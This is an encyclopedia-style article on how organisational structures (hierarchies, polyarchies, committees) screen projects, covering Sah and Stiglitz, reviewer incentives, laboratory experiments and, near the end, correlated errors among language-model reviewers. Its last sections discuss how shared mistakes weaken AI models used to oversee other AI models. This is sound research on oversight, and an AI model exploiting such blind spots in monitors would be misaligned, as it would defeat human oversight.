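Competing firms are stricter than the layers of a hierarchy, but less strict than a common owner would want. When one bank refuses a promising application, the other may still make the loan and earn the profit. The first bank ignores that profit, so it treats a refusal as more costly than it is for the two banks together. Sah and Stiglitz note that a polyarchy of independent firms generally earns less than it would if someone set both thresholds to maximize combined profit.

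When 70% of applications are good and errors run up to $2,000, independent banks approve all the good applications and 75% of the bad ones, earning $47,500 per 100 applications. If one owner set the same threshold for both banks and still let either approve a loan alone, they would approve 86% of good applications and 23% of bad ones and earn about $53,100. The owner could earn $55,000 with unequal thresholds, but only by making one bank so strict that it never approved anything the other would refuse. Putting two reviewing units under one owner can therefore reduce false approvals even if the owner doesn't require a second approval.

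The comparison changes again if an organization must approve a fixed number of projects, as in Sah and Stiglitz's example of a limited number of dam sites. A polyarchy must then use a higher threshold than a hierarchy to avoid approving too many projects, and whichever structure accepts more good projects also accepts fewer bad ones. If the officers with bounded errors must make exactly 30 loans from 100 applications, 40 of which are good, a polyarchy can choose 30 good ones. A hierarchy whose layers share a threshold would choose about 25 good ones and 5 bad ones. Under a fixed quota, a polyarchy no longer approves more projects in total, but whether it does better than a hierarchy, and by how much, still depends on the shape of the error distribution.

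### What reviewers tell each other

These results assume that the firms in a polyarchy don't communicate with each other, and that a lower layer of a hierarchy tells the upper one only that it approves. Sah and Stiglitz consider what would change if reviewers communicated more.

The simplest addition to a polyarchy is a label on rejected projects, which lets a firm be stricter towards projects that a competitor has refused. Without labels, the firm cannot distinguish these from new projects and has to use one threshold for both. In the example with 70% good applications, each bank refuses only applications that it has proved bad, so if the banks labelled their refusals, each would turn away all of the other's rejects. The share of bad applications approved would fall from 75% to 50%, and the profit would rise from $47,500 to $55,000. However, the firms have to pay for the labels. Labels would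 be useless in a hierarchy, where nobody reviews a rejected project again.

A hierarchy gains if the lower officer forwards an estimate along with each approval, because the upper officer can then judge the application on both estimates. When 30% of applications are good, the lower officer could forward every application not proved bad, and the upper officer could approve any that either estimate proved good. The hierarchy would then approve 75% of good applications and no bad ones, the same as the polyarchy.

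### The cost of careful review

The model so far fixes the accuracy of each estimate, but reviewers also decide how carefully to examine a project. Sah and Stiglitz extend the model by letting each reviewer spend more per project to get a more accurate estimate.

Competing firms have a reason to spend too much on accuracy. Some of the good projects that a firm finds through better screening are ones its competitor would have found anyway, and each project it refuses adds to the competitor's reviewing costs. The firm ignores both effects. A hierarchy has to decide which layer should be more careful. Accuracy in the lower layer improves the pool that the upper layer sees, but it costs more because the lower layer reviews more projects. Spending less there risks losing good projects permanently. Sah and Stiglitz could not establish in general which structure would review more accurately.

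Gehrig (2004), in *Organizational Form and Information Acquisition*, showed that an organization's structure affects its reviewers' incentives to gather information, and that this effect can reverse Sah and Stiglitz's ranking of the structures. He also discussed the consequences for research joint ventures, in which companies combine research they could have pursued separately.

Reviewers may also leave the work of examining a project to someone else, because it takes effort. Swank and Visser (2006), in *The Consequences of Endogenizing Information*, criticized the literature that followed Sah and Stiglitz for ignoring this. They model a hierarchy of two reviewers who judge a project that would lose money on average if nobody examined it. Each reviewer is either competent, in which case examining the project reveals whether it is good, or incompetent, in which case it reveals nothing. Neither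 reviewer knows which type they are. Examining the project takes effort, and both reviewers care about the project's success and about whether others think them competent.

The first reviewer has a weaker incentive to make the effort to examine a project, even if reputation does not matter. If each reviewer has a 50% chance of being competent, then in about 19% of cases the first one's examination stops a project that the second would have approved. The second one's examination stops about 38% of the projects that the first has approved. Each examination takes the same effort, but half of the projects never reach the second reviewer. To isolate the effect of reputation, Swank and Visser assume the effort is small enough that both reviewers would still find it worthwhile.

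Reputation mainly affects the second reviewer. Competent reviewers always agree with each other, so a disagreement suggests that at least one is incompetent. If each reviewer again has a 50% chance of being competent, a second reviewer who agrees with a hard-working colleague appears 60% likely to be competent, and one who disagrees appears 33% likely. A second reviewer who cares enough about looking competent will approve whatever the first one approves, and will stop examining the project because the result would not change the decision.

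The first reviewer can anticipate this and immediately forward the project unexamined. The second reviewer then knows that nobody has looked at it yet and has a reason to do the work. When the two are similar in ability, the first reviewer prefers this to doing the work alone. If the first reviewer is much more likely to be competent, they do the work and the second approves without looking. In both cases, an organization that requires two approvals gets only one real review. Swank and Visser found that this happens under a wider range of conditions than the copying that would occur if examining a project took no effort, because even a reviewer who would act on a negative finding may not think the examination is worth the effort.

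In a variant of the model, reviewers dislike disagreeing with a colleague. The first reviewer may then forward a project without examining it, even though the second would examine it carefully either way, because the second cannot contradict a reviewer who has made no recommendation.

These results assume that nobody observes how the project turns out. If the outcome fully revealed the project's quality, reviewers would gain a reputation by being right, and agreement among them would not matter. Swank and Visser argue that similar results hold if outcomes are visible but depend partly on factors no reviewer could have observed, and only competent reviewers tend to see the same things.

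As an illustration, they compare Dutch literary publishers with a Dutch bank. At the publishers, a second editor reads a manuscript if the first one likes it. At the bank, one financial analyst judges the merits of a standard loan of up to €250,000, and the next step only checks whether the analyst had the authority to approve it. Their model would explain the difference if analysts cared more about reputation, and less about the product, than editors do. They did not test this explanation against others, such as the cost of a second review for a small loan.

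Ishida (2009), in *Why Hierarchy?*, found that if it is hard enough to motivate people to gather information, the best contract often gives one person more responsibility than another. He uses "hierarchy" to mean this unequal division of responsibility, not approvals in series. Swank and Visser suggest that organizations appoint a first reviewer who is less likely to be competent, because the second will then be less inclined to defer. They also suggest leaving the decision to a single reviewer, or asking two reviewers for independent recommendations so that neither can copy the other.

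## Committees, mixed structures and shared errors

Two reviewers in series or in parallel can reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other. An organization with three or more reviewers can reduce both if the reviewers do not all misjudge the same projects. Suppose again that each loan officer has fixed approval rates of 80% for good applications and 30% for bad ones.

### Arrangements that reduce both mistakes

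A bank could ask three officers to vote and lend if at least two approve. If each officer approves an application with probability p, exactly two approve it with probability 3p²(1 − p) and all three with probability p³, for a total of 3p² − 2p³. The committee therefore approves 89.6% of good applications and 21.6% of bad ones. It does better than one officer on both counts because it is wrong only if at least two officers make the same mistake.

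Four officers can achieve something similar if they are arranged partly in series and partly in parallel. The bank could open two branches, each a hierarchy of two officers, and lend if either branch approves, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p²)². Or it could set up two stages of two officers each, and let an application through a stage if either officer approves it. An application then passes both stages with probability [p(2 − p)]².

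The table compares these arrangements for 100 good and 100 bad applications, with $1,000 gained on each good loan and $1,000 lost on each bad one. Every committee member reviews every application, while in the other arrangements, reviewing stops once the outcome is settled. Profits exclude the cost of reviewing.

| Arrangement | Good approved | Bad approved | Reviews per application | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
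| One officer | 80.0% | 30.0% | 1.0 | $50,000 |
| Hierarchy of two | 64.0% | 9.0% | 1.6 | $55,000 |
| Polyarchy of two | 96.0% | 51.0% | 1.5 | $45,000 |
| Committee, two of three | 89.6% | 21.6% | 3.0 | $68,000 |
| Two branches of two | 87.0% | 17.2% | 2.5 | $69,900 |
| Two stages of two | 92.2% | 26.0% | 2.5 | $66,200 |
| Committee, three of four | 81.9% | 8.4% | 4.0 | $73,600 |

The two branches earn about $19,900 more than a single officer but carry out 293 more reviews, so the bank gains only if a review costs less than about $68.

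The three-of-four committee earns more than either mixed arrangement of four officers. When officers are identical and err independently, the number of approvals matters, but not who gave them. A two-two split is slightly more likely for a bad application than for a good one, and the committee rejects every application that gets one. The two branches accept such an application if both approvals come from the same branch. No arrangement of the same four verdicts can do better than the best voting rule, so the advantage of branches and stages is that they need fewer reviews.

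These arrangements do not suit every reviewer. Each one raises the approval rate if p is above a certain crossing point and lowers it if p is below. The crossing point is 50% for a two-of-three vote, about 62% for the two branches and about 38% for the two stages. An arrangement reduces both mistakes only if its crossing point lies between the reviewer's approval rates for bad and good projects. Suppose the bank's officers are strict and approve 60% of good applications and 10% of bad ones. In two branches, they would approve 59% of good applications and 2% of bad ones, so false rejections would rise slightly. In two stages, they would approve 71% and 4%, which reduces both mistakes.

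### How many approvals to require

A committee can choose k, the number of approvals it requires, by weighing votes as evidence, as a bank can when two officers disagree. If each officer approves 80% of good applications and 30% of bad ones, each approval favours an application by 2.67 to 1 and each refusal counts against it by 3.5 to 1. If three of five officers approve, the votes favour the application by 2.67³ to 3.5², or about 1.5 to 1. The committee should lend if this ratio exceeds β, the expected loss from bad projects divided by the expected gain from good ones if the bank accepted everything.

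Sah turned this reasoning into a formula. If p₁ and p₂ are a reviewer's approval rates for good and bad projects, the best k is the smallest whole number above

K = [ln β + n ln((1 − p₂)/(1 − p₁))] / [ln(p₁/p₂) + ln((1 − p₂)/(1 − p₁))],

unless the pool is so good or so bad that an extreme rule is best. For 80%/30% officers this is roughly 0.56n + 0.45 ln β.

If half of the applications are good, a committee of five such officers should require three approvals when a bad loan loses as much as a good one earns. It should require four when a bad loan loses ten times as much, and all five when it loses a hundred times as much. Reducing the share of good applications from one in two to one in eleven has the same effect as making the loss ten times larger.

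A majority vote is best if reviewers make both mistakes equally often and a random project breaks even. Sah and Stiglitz worked out how the rule should change in other cases. As a committee grows, the best number of required approvals, k, grows by less than the number of new members. If reviewers make both mistakes equally often, k rises by one for every two new members. It rises faster if they are likelier to accept a bad project than to reject a good one, and more slowly in the opposite case. When β is 1, a committee of nine 80%/30% officers should require six approvals, and a committee of nine strict officers should require only three.

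The best k can rise or fall as reviewers improve. Sah and Stiglitz found that it moves towards a simple majority if reviewers are as likely to reject a good application as to approve a bad one. Suppose that half of the applications are good and a bad loan loses ten times what a good one earns. A committee of five should require unanimity if each member judges 65% of applications correctly, four votes if each judges 80% correctly, and three if each judges 95% correctly. If the pool is good enough that fewer than half of the votes should suffice, k should rise as reviewers improve.

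### How many reviewers to use

If reviewing cost nothing, adding members would always help a committee that chose k well, so the best size depends on the cost of reviewing. With equally many good and bad applications, equal stakes and a cost of $10 per review, the best committee of 80%/30% officers has eight members and requires five approvals. At $30 per review it has three members and requires two approvals, and above $45 a single officer is best. Sah and Stiglitz found the same pattern in general, under some technical conditions. As members become more expensive, the best committee has fewer members and requires fewer approvals, but the number of approvals falls by less than the number of members.

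Hierarchies and polyarchies cannot adjust k, the number of approvals required, so they can adapt only by changing their number of layers or units. When the pool of applications is better, a hierarchy should have fewer layers but a polyarchy should have more units. Both should have fewer when reviewing is expensive. If reviewing is free and half of the applications are good, a hierarchy whose officers approve 80% of good applications and 30% of bad ones should have two layers when the stakes are equal, meaning that a bad loan loses as much as a good loan earns, and four when a bad loan loses ten times as much. With the same officers and free reviewing, a polyarchy should have three units if 90% of applications are good and the stakes are equal.

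When reviews are expensive, hierarchies and polyarchies also have an advantage over committees of the same size because they use fewer reviews. If each officer in a polyarchy approves 80% of good applications and 30% of bad ones, a good application receives at most 1.25 reviews on average and a bad one 3.3, however large the polyarchy is. A committee of fifty would review each application fifty times.

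Delay can offset this saving. Committee members can all review a project at once, but a hierarchy accepts a project only after every layer has reviewed it in turn. Sah and Stiglitz note that waiting lowers a project's value and that a competitor may finish first, as in a patent race. An accepted project waits less in a polyarchy than in a hierarchy, because review ends at the first approval. They conclude that polyarchies may have an advantage where many reviewers are worth having.

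### Between hierarchy and polyarchy

Later writers studied the intermediate structures more systematically. In *Design of Decision-Making Organizations*, Christensen and Knudsen (2010) developed a method for analysing the full range of structures between the two extremes. They proved how to build the most reliable structures possible with a given number of people, and applied the method to a bank. In *An Efficient Frontier in Organization Design*, Csaszar (2013) built on the same tradition with a model that relates an organization's structure to how much it explores new possibilities and how much it exploits what it already knows.

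The efficient frontier contains the structures that no alternative beats on both mistakes. Suppose a bank can use up to four officers, each of whom approves 80% of good applications and 30% of bad ones. The hierarchy of two is not on the frontier, because a committee of four that requires three approvals makes fewer false approvals and fewer false rejections. The polyarchy of two is not on it either, because a committee of four that requires two approvals does better on both, accepting 97% of good applications and 35% of bad ones. But both pairs are cheaper to run than the committees, so a bank with expensive officers might still choose one of them.

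The performance of a mixed structure also depends on where each person is placed. *How Decisions Can Be Organized*, in the *Journal of Organization Design*, lists among its practical problems where inexperienced decision makers do the least harm. Suppose a loan needs the approval of a senior officer and at least one of two junior officers. With three 80%/30% officers, the bank earns $61,500 on the 200 applications. If someone who tosses a coin replaces one junior officer, it earns $52,500. If the coin-tosser replaces the senior officer instead, it earns only $22,500, because there is no second officer at that stage to stop a bad application or save a good one.

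*The Efficiency of Mediocrity*, an unfinished draft by Jaspersen and Kretschmer (2019), compares two parallel branches of two reviewers each with a hierarchy and a polyarchy of four. It shows how an organization's probability of approving a project rises with a single reviewer's probability of approving it. In a polyarchy, the organization's probability rises fastest when each reviewer approves almost no projects; in a hierarchy, when each approves almost all; and with two branches, when each approves about 58%. The branches therefore have an advantage when reviewers' approval rates for bad and good projects lie on either side of the middle.

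The 80%/30% officers fit this description. On the 200 applications, four of them would earn about $40,000 in a hierarchy, about $24,000 in a polyarchy and almost $70,000 in two branches. If a bad loan loses as much as a good one earns, the branches are the best of the three when between 26% and 82% of applications are good. If a bad loan loses ten times as much, the range is 78% to 98%.

Jaspersen and Kretschmer also let each organization choose its reviewers' threshold, and found that the branches still do best when a random project roughly breaks even, though their advantage can become small. With bell-shaped errors that have a standard deviation of about $1,150, the branches would earn about $81,000 on the 200 applications at their best threshold, and the hierarchy and the polyarchy of four would each earn about $79,000 at theirs. An organization that can tell its reviewers to be stricter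 or more lenient therefore loses much less by having the wrong structure.

Jaspersen and Kretschmer open their draft by suggesting that pools of projects with differently skewed payoffs call for different decision structures, even if the projects are worth the same on average. Most of a venture capital firm's investments lose a limited amount and a few earn a great deal, so the firm lets one partner champion a proposal. The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must avoid rare but serious harm, so a new drug can be rejected at any of several stages.

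Their model does not support this when the average project is worth zero. Suppose that 10% of projects gain $9,000 and 90% lose $1,000, or that 90% gain $1,000 and 10% lose $9,000. Both pools break even, so β is 1 in both, and reviewers with the same error rates should use the same structure. Letting reviewers adjust their thresholds doesn't change this, because good and bad projects are $10,000 apart in both pools and therefore equally hard to distinguish. The model could explain the contrast between venture capital and drug approval only if the two pools differed in average value or their reviewers differed in accuracy.

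Structure can also affect an organization's attitude to risk when its members want different things. Csaszar and Eklund derived the preferences that an outsider would infer from an organization's choices. When every member must approve a project, the inferred preferences are close to those of whichever member values it least, which makes the organization more averse to risk. An organization that needs only one member's approval takes more risks, because its inferred preferences are close to those of whichever member values the project most.

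Many real organizations are simple, even though complicated structures can outperform simple ones. Sah and Stiglitz tentatively suggest that this is because simple structures may cope better with change. A complicated structure designed for one pool of projects may do worse than a simple one when the pool changes.

### Perfect decisions from imperfect reviewers

The Moore–Shannon theorem, that enough unreliable relays can form a reliable circuit, relies on repetition. Sah and Stiglitz's version for organizations starts with a suitable committee, replaces each member with a copy of the whole committee, and repeats the replacement. Suppose each officer approves 80% of good applications and 30% of bad ones. If each member of a two-of-three committee is itself a two-of-three committee of these officers, the nine officers approve 97.0% of good applications and 12.0% of bad ones. After another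 round, 27 officers approve 99.7% and 4.0%. With 81 officers, the bank would approve nearly every good application and about 0.5% of the bad ones.

A single committee of nine that required five votes would do better than the nested version on both counts, approving 98.0% of good applications and 9.9% of bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz point out that both error rates of any simple committee approach zero as it grows, provided that the required share of votes lies between the reviewers' approval rates for bad and good projects.

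This supports Sah's objection that the theorem depends on having unlimited components, not on any particular structure. The eight-member committee that was best when each review cost $10 still rejects 5.6% of good applications and approves 5.8% of bad ones. Adding reviewers would cost more than it would save by reducing these errors.

### When reviewers share mistakes

All of these gains depend on reviewers making their mistakes independently. Haifeng Li and Mo Hai drop this assumption in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They give each reviewer i a score for a project,

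Zᵢ = √ρ W + √(1 − ρ) εᵢ,

and the reviewer approves if the score is no higher than Φ⁻¹(p). A high score counts against the project. W is a factor that affects every reviewer in the same way, such as an economic forecast that all of a bank's officers use, and εᵢ is the reviewer's own error. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Φ(x) is the probability that such a variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses this, so Φ⁻¹(0.8) is about 0.84.

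The correlation ρ determines how much of the score the reviewers share. If ρ is 0, the reviewers are independent, and as ρ approaches 1, their verdicts become identical. Each reviewer approves with probability p at any ρ, so a higher correlation makes reviewers agree more often without changing any reviewer's accuracy. The table shows the results for two 80%/30% officers.

| Correlation ρ | Hierarchy: good approved | Hierarchy: bad approved | Polyarchy: good approved | Polyarchy: bad approved |
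|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 9% | 96% | 51% |
| 0.3 | 67% | 13% | 93% | 47% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 17% | 90% | 43% |
| 0.9 | 75% | 24% | 85% | 36% |
| 1 | 80% | 30% | 80% | 30% |

As the correlation rises, the hierarchy gradually loses its protection against bad applications but rejects fewer good ones. The polyarchy gradually loses its ability to rescue good applications but accepts fewer bad ones. The hierarchy's $10,000 advantage on the 200 applications falls to about $5,300 at a correlation of 0.6.

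A correlation of 0.6 between the officers' scores produces a correlation of only about 0.4 between their verdicts on applications of the same kind. Yet it almost doubles the hierarchy's false approvals. It is also close to the average that Li and Hai measured between AI models from different families.

In a mixed structure, it also matters which reviewers share their mistakes. Suppose the four officers in the two-branch bank form two pairs, and the members of each pair always give the same verdict. If each pair shares a branch, the second officer in each branch adds nothing, and the bank behaves like a polyarchy of two independent officers. If each branch instead has one officer from each pair, the branches always agree, and the bank behaves like a hierarchy of two.

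### The limit on majority votes

Correlation also keeps a committee that votes by majority from approaching perfection as it grows. In a very large committee, the reviewers' own errors average out, but the shared factor W affects everyone and remains. The majority errs whenever W is unfavourable enough to push more than half of the reviewers to the wrong verdict. Li and Hai show that the probability of this is

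Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where p now stands for the probability that one reviewer judges correctly and ρ is greater than 0.

If reviewers are each right 80% of the time and their correlation is 0.6, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.84 and √ρ is 0.77. The formula then gives a limiting error rate of Φ(−1.09), or about 14%. A single reviewer errs 20% of the time, so even an unlimited number of voters would remove less than a third of the mistakes. The limit would be about 6% at a correlation of 0.3 and 19% at 0.9.

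The 80%/30% officers approve 80% of good applications and 30% of bad ones. With a correlation of 0.6, even an infinitely large committee of them, voting by majority, would reject 14% of good applications and approve 25% of bad ones. Three independent officers voting by majority would reject only 10% of good applications and approve only 22% of bad ones.

A different threshold can shift mistakes from one kind to the other but cannot eliminate them. If the infinite committee required 60% of the votes, it would make each mistake about 19% of the time and earn $62,200 on the 200 applications. With equal stakes and equal numbers of good and bad applications, no other way of combining that committee's votes could earn more, but three independent officers would earn $68,000.

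The size of the loss on a bad loan also matters much more when errors are correlated. Suppose each officer approves 80% of good applications and 30% of bad ones. If their errors are independent, a very large committee should require about 56% of the votes whether a bad loan loses as much as a good one earns or ten times as much, because it makes almost no mistakes in either case. If the correlation is 0.6, the best requirement rises from 60% when the loss equals the gain to about 97% when it is ten times the gain. The committee would then approve only 1.4% of bad applications but reject two thirds of good ones.

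### Why unanimous approval can be weak evidence

Li and Hai allow the correlation between errors to differ for good and bad projects. A loan applicant with forged accounts may deceive every officer who relies on them, while officers judging an honest application may make unrelated mistakes. Errors would then be more strongly correlated on bad applications than on good ones.

In an extreme case, five officers each approve 80% of good applications and 30% of bad ones, judging the good ones independently but always agreeing on the bad ones. They unanimously approve 33% of good applications (0.8⁵) and 30% of bad ones, so unanimous approval barely helps to distinguish good applications from bad. Exactly four of the five approve 41% of good applications and no bad ones, so an application with exactly one refusal must be good. With nine officers, unanimous approval would be evidence against an application,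 because all nine would approve only 13% of good applications but still 30% of bad ones.

A weaker version of this effect occurs when the correlations differ less. Li and Hai give an example with nine reviewers who each approve 75% of good projects and 25% of bad ones, and whose errors are more strongly correlated on bad projects than on good ones. Approval by all nine is weaker evidence of quality than approval by eight. In very large committees of this kind, the best rule either rejects every project or accepts only those whose share of approvals is above one limit and below another.

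A hierarchy cannot follow such a rule, because it stops reviewing at the first refusal and never finds out whether the remaining reviewers would have approved.

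## Controlled tests on human pairs and panels of AI models

The theory's predictions depend on whether reviewers change their standards to suit the structure they work in, and on how often they make the same mistakes. Experiments with pairs of people have tested how standards change, and large collections of verdicts from language models now show how often AI reviewers make the same mistakes.

### Two-person structures in the laboratory

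Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2021), in *Context and Aggregation*, recreated Sah and Stiglitz's structures in a Danish laboratory with 176 participants. Each participant sat alone in a cubicle and judged images of a red circle on a horizontal line. The circle's size and position varied at random, and a hidden formula combined them into a quality score. About half of the images had a positive score and counted as good. Participants gained a point for approving a good image, lost one for approving a bad image, and neither gained nor lost points for rejecting an image. They had to learn from experience that large circles, and circles far to the right, were usually worth approving.

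Participants practised alone on 100 images, then judged 200 more for money, either alone or with an anonymous partner they could not talk to. A session lasted about an hour and paid about $25 on average. Participants found out whether an image was good only if they had reviewed it themselves and their pair had approved it.

The pairs worked in five structures. In the ordinary hierarchy, the same person always reviewed first. In the competitive polyarchy, the computer chose at random who reviewed first, and whoever approved an image kept the whole gain or loss, as a firm would. The other structures varied the order of review and the division of points, to separate the effects of these from those of the approval rule. The table shows the results for the last 50 images, when participants had largely stopped improving.

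| Structure | Sample | Who reviews first | Who gets the points | Good images rejected | Bad images approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 18 people | – | – | 15.0% | 11.4% | 87.1% |
| Hierarchy | 16 pairs | Always the same person | Both | 29.4% | 7.3% | 82.4% |
| Hierarchy, random order | 15 pairs | Random | Both | 26.2% | 7.6% | 83.3% |
| Competitive polyarchy | 15 pairs | Random | Whoever approves | 4.0% | 24.4% | 85.7% |
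| Polyarchy, shared pay | 15 pairs | Random | Both | 4.6% | 27.7% | 83.6% |
| Polyarchy, shared pay, fixed order | 18 pairs | Always the same person | Both | 6.3% | 30.8% | 81.4% |

Both hierarchies made fewer false approvals and more false rejections than a person working alone, and all three polyarchies did the opposite. Sah and Stiglitz's central result therefore held even though participants were free to change their standards. The ranking reverses in Sah and Stiglitz's example with bounded errors and an equal mix of good and bad projects, but it did not reverse here, where participants' chance of approving an image rose along a smooth S-shaped curve as its quality improved.

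None of the pairs did better than people working alone, who earned about 36 points per 100 images. Pairs in the competitive polyarchy earned about the same, and pairs in the ordinary hierarchy earned about 30. The pairs also carried out more reviews. With equal stakes and equal numbers of good and bad images, two reviewers who chose their thresholds well should have beaten one.

### Did people adjust their thresholds?

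In theory, members of a hierarchy should be more lenient than a person working alone, and members of a polyarchy should be stricter, especially if they share the points.

Thresholds can be compared by how often someone would approve an image exactly on the border between good and bad. Christensen and colleagues' fitted curves imply that a lone participant would approve such an image about 44% of the time. If the members of a pair judged as sharply as lone participants, the best approval rate for each member would be about 70% in a hierarchy, 42% in a competitive polyarchy and 30% in a polyarchy with shared pay.

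Members of both hierarchies moved in the predicted direction, to between 56% and 59%. Members of the polyarchies with random order did not become stricter, and their figures were between 44% and 50%. When the order in a polyarchy was fixed, the person who always went first moved in the opposite direction to the one predicted, to about 57%.

The evidence that hierarchy members became more lenient is modest. Christensen and colleagues used one-sided tests, which count only a change in the predicted direction. With two-sided tests, the results for the ordinary hierarchy would narrowly miss statistical significance at the usual 5% level, though those for the hierarchy with random order would remain significant. The sample was also too small to show whether the members had stopped short of the best threshold. Christensen and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from companies, a study by Reitzig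 and Maciejovsky which found that middle managers pass on fewer ideas when the hierarchy around them is steeper.

To explain why people adjust in a hierarchy but not in a polyarchy, Christensen and colleagues suggest that approvals attract attention because they bring points and feedback, while rejections bring neither. In a hierarchy every approval needs both partners, which reminds them that they depend on each other. In a polyarchy either partner can approve alone, so the dependence is easier to overlook. The experiment did not test this explanation.

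Sharing the points made no detectable difference to thresholds in a polyarchy. Pairs that shared points approved 27.7% of bad images, compared with 24.4% for competing pairs, a difference well within sampling error. After a merger, a common owner would want each unit to be stricter. Because a shared interest in the result did not produce that strictness in the laboratory, the owner may have to set the units' thresholds directly.

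### Weaker judgment in pairs

Sah and Stiglitz's main analysis assumes that reviewers can change their thresholds but not their accuracy. The experiment undermines that assumption, because members of both hierarchies and of the polyarchy with shared pay and random order became worse at telling good images from bad ones, which increases both kinds of mistake. In the competitive polyarchy, the decline was smaller and statistically uncertain.

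A possible reason is that people make less effort when a partner is also checking. *Role ambiguity and endogenous adaptation*, an undated working paper by Christensen, Knudsen and Warglien, develops this explanation. It appears to analyse the same sessions rather than report a replication, since it describes the same task and structures and its two experiments had 107 and 69 participants, or 176 in total.

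The working paper calculates what each structure would have done if its members had judged as lone participants did, and compares this with what happened over all 200 images.

| Structure | Bad approved: predicted | Bad approved: observed | Good rejected: predicted | Good rejected: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | 5.9% | 7.7% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Hierarchy, random order | 5.9% | 7.8% | 25.8% | 28.9% |
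| Competitive polyarchy | 30.6% | 30.0% | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| Polyarchy, shared pay | 30.6% | 30.8% | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| Polyarchy, shared pay, fixed order | 30.6% | 36.0% | 4.1% | 6.0% |

The predictions also show how reviewers can make the same mistakes without sharing information. The calculation assumes that a lone participant approves 18.2% of bad images. If every bad image were equally hard, two participants in a hierarchy would approve 3.3% of them. The predicted figure is 5.9% because mistakes cluster on borderline images, which are likely to mislead both partners.

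The predictions were close for the polyarchies with random order. They were too optimistic for both structures with a fixed order and, to a lesser extent, for the hierarchy with random order. According to the working paper, people with a fixed role can see how to exploit the structure. Someone who knows that a partner will check every approval can approve doubtful images and rely on the partner to judge them. People whose position keeps changing find this harder to work out, so they keep judging as if they were alone. The working paper concludes that organizations could keep roles ambiguous to discourage this free-riding.

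The evidence for this account is indirect, because Christensen and colleagues measured neither effort nor how well people understood their role. The instructions did not tell participants which position they held or whether it was fixed. Response times give mixed support. People in the ordinary hierarchy decided relatively quickly, which is consistent with making less effort. But people in the fixed-order polyarchy took significantly longer, although the working paper concludes that they were free-riding too.

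Some of the apparent loss of effort may also come from differences in the images people reviewed. Members of the ordinary hierarchy correctly rejected 70% of the bad images they saw, compared with about 82% for lone participants. But the upper member sees only bad images that the lower member has wrongly approved, and these tend to be difficult. By the working paper's predictions, an upper member as able as a lone participant would reject only about 68% of them. If the reported figure weights both members equally, their average would be 75% even with no loss of effort, so the difficult images would explain more than half of the drop. Random order would dilute this effect, because each person would review many fresh images as well as ones a partner had approved.

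The 2021 article avoids this problem by accounting for each image's quality, and its results fit the role explanation less well. It finds weaker judgment in the random-order hierarchy, where roles were ambiguous, but no significant loss in the person who always went first in the fixed-order polyarchy, whose role was about as clear as possible.

In that article, Christensen and colleagues put more weight on feedback. The person who goes first in a fixed-order polyarchy sees every image and learns the result of each approval, just as a lone participant does. The partner sees mostly bad images, rejects most of them and so learns almost nothing, and the partner's judgment deteriorated more than anyone else's. In a hierarchy, the lower member gets no feedback on an approval that the upper member overrules. Judgment declined somewhat even among competing pairs, who had no reason to rely on each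 other, but it declined less than in the other pairs, so free-riding may still have contributed.

The decline in judgment is therefore better established than its cause. In the ordinary hierarchy, both members' judgment declined by about the same amount, whereas in Swank and Visser's model the first reviewer has the weaker incentive to examine a project. However, the partners were anonymous and had no reputation to protect, so the experiment could not show the deference to a colleague that the model also predicts.

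### Shared mistakes among language models

Researchers can collect far more verdicts from language models than from people, so they can measure correlated errors directly. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* presents a theory and reports 174,384 votes by 28 language models on four tasks. Each task asked for a single word, "approve" or "reject".

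The models checked 400 claims against a passage of evidence and 400 answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. They also checked 400 solutions to school mathematics problems, with an arithmetic error planted in half of the solutions, and 357 short programs, with a bug planted in 157. Twenty of the models, from ten families, were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. The other eight were commercial models from different companies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model judged every item four times, including three times at a setting that adds randomness to its answers.

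Asking the same model repeatedly provided almost no protection against errors. The median latent correlation between repeated answers was 1.00 (mean 0.84), and a majority vote among three answers was barely better than a single answer. A developer that ran one AI reviewer three times and required all three approvals would usually get the equivalent of one review, even though the procedure is formally a hierarchy of three.

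Different models were more useful but far from independent. Between open-weight models from different families, the average correlation was 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones, and most correlations for individual pairs fell between 0.24 and 0.85. If every reviewer is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of unlimited reviewers would make 21% as many mistakes as a single reviewer at a correlation of 0.24, and 90% as many at 0.85. The near-equal averages give no sign that these models generally share more mistakes on bad items, which is when unanimous approval becomes suspicious. Some pairs did share more mistakes on bad items, especially on factual claims and misconceptions.

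Choosing models from different families did not clearly help. Open-weight models from the same family had an average correlation of 0.48 on bad items, compared with 0.60 for models from different families. But the two groups also differed in size, ability and the tasks on which the correlation could be measured. After adjusting for ability and task, Li and Hai found no clear difference. An organization that wants independent AI reviewers would therefore have to measure how often they make the same mistakes.

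Letting models reason before answering reduced shared mistakes among the eleven open-weight models that Li and Hai retested. Their correlation on bad items fell by 0.36 on programs, 0.19 on factual claims and 0.17 on misconceptions, with a smaller and uncertain fall on mathematics. Among the eight commercial models, the correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.84 on factual claims and from 0.78 to 0.76 on misconceptions, but both changes could be due to chance.

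The high figures for commercial models come from very few pairs. Li and Hai could estimate a correlation only if each model in a pair approved 5% to 95% of the good items and 5% to 95% of the bad ones. A model that almost never approves a bad item makes too few mistakes to compare with another model's. Among commercial models run without reasoning, only three pairs qualified on factual claims, ten on misconceptions, one on mathematics and none on programs. The data therefore provide little evidence about whether the best reviewers make the same rare mistakes, which matters most for a safety check.

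Adding more models to a majority vote brought limited gains. Increasing the number from three to 25 reduced the average loss from mistakes by about 21% on factual claims, 13% on programs and 11% on misconceptions. On mathematics, where many of the small models did little better than chance, it increased the loss by about 3%.

According to Li and Hai's summary, Kim and colleagues (2025) also found correlated errors across a large panel of language models, with patterns related to the models' providers and abilities, and examined what this means for hiring. In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) linked the similarity between models both to their ability and to bias when one model judges another, which is a concern for anyone who hopes to use AI models to check other AI models.

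### Choosing how many models must approve

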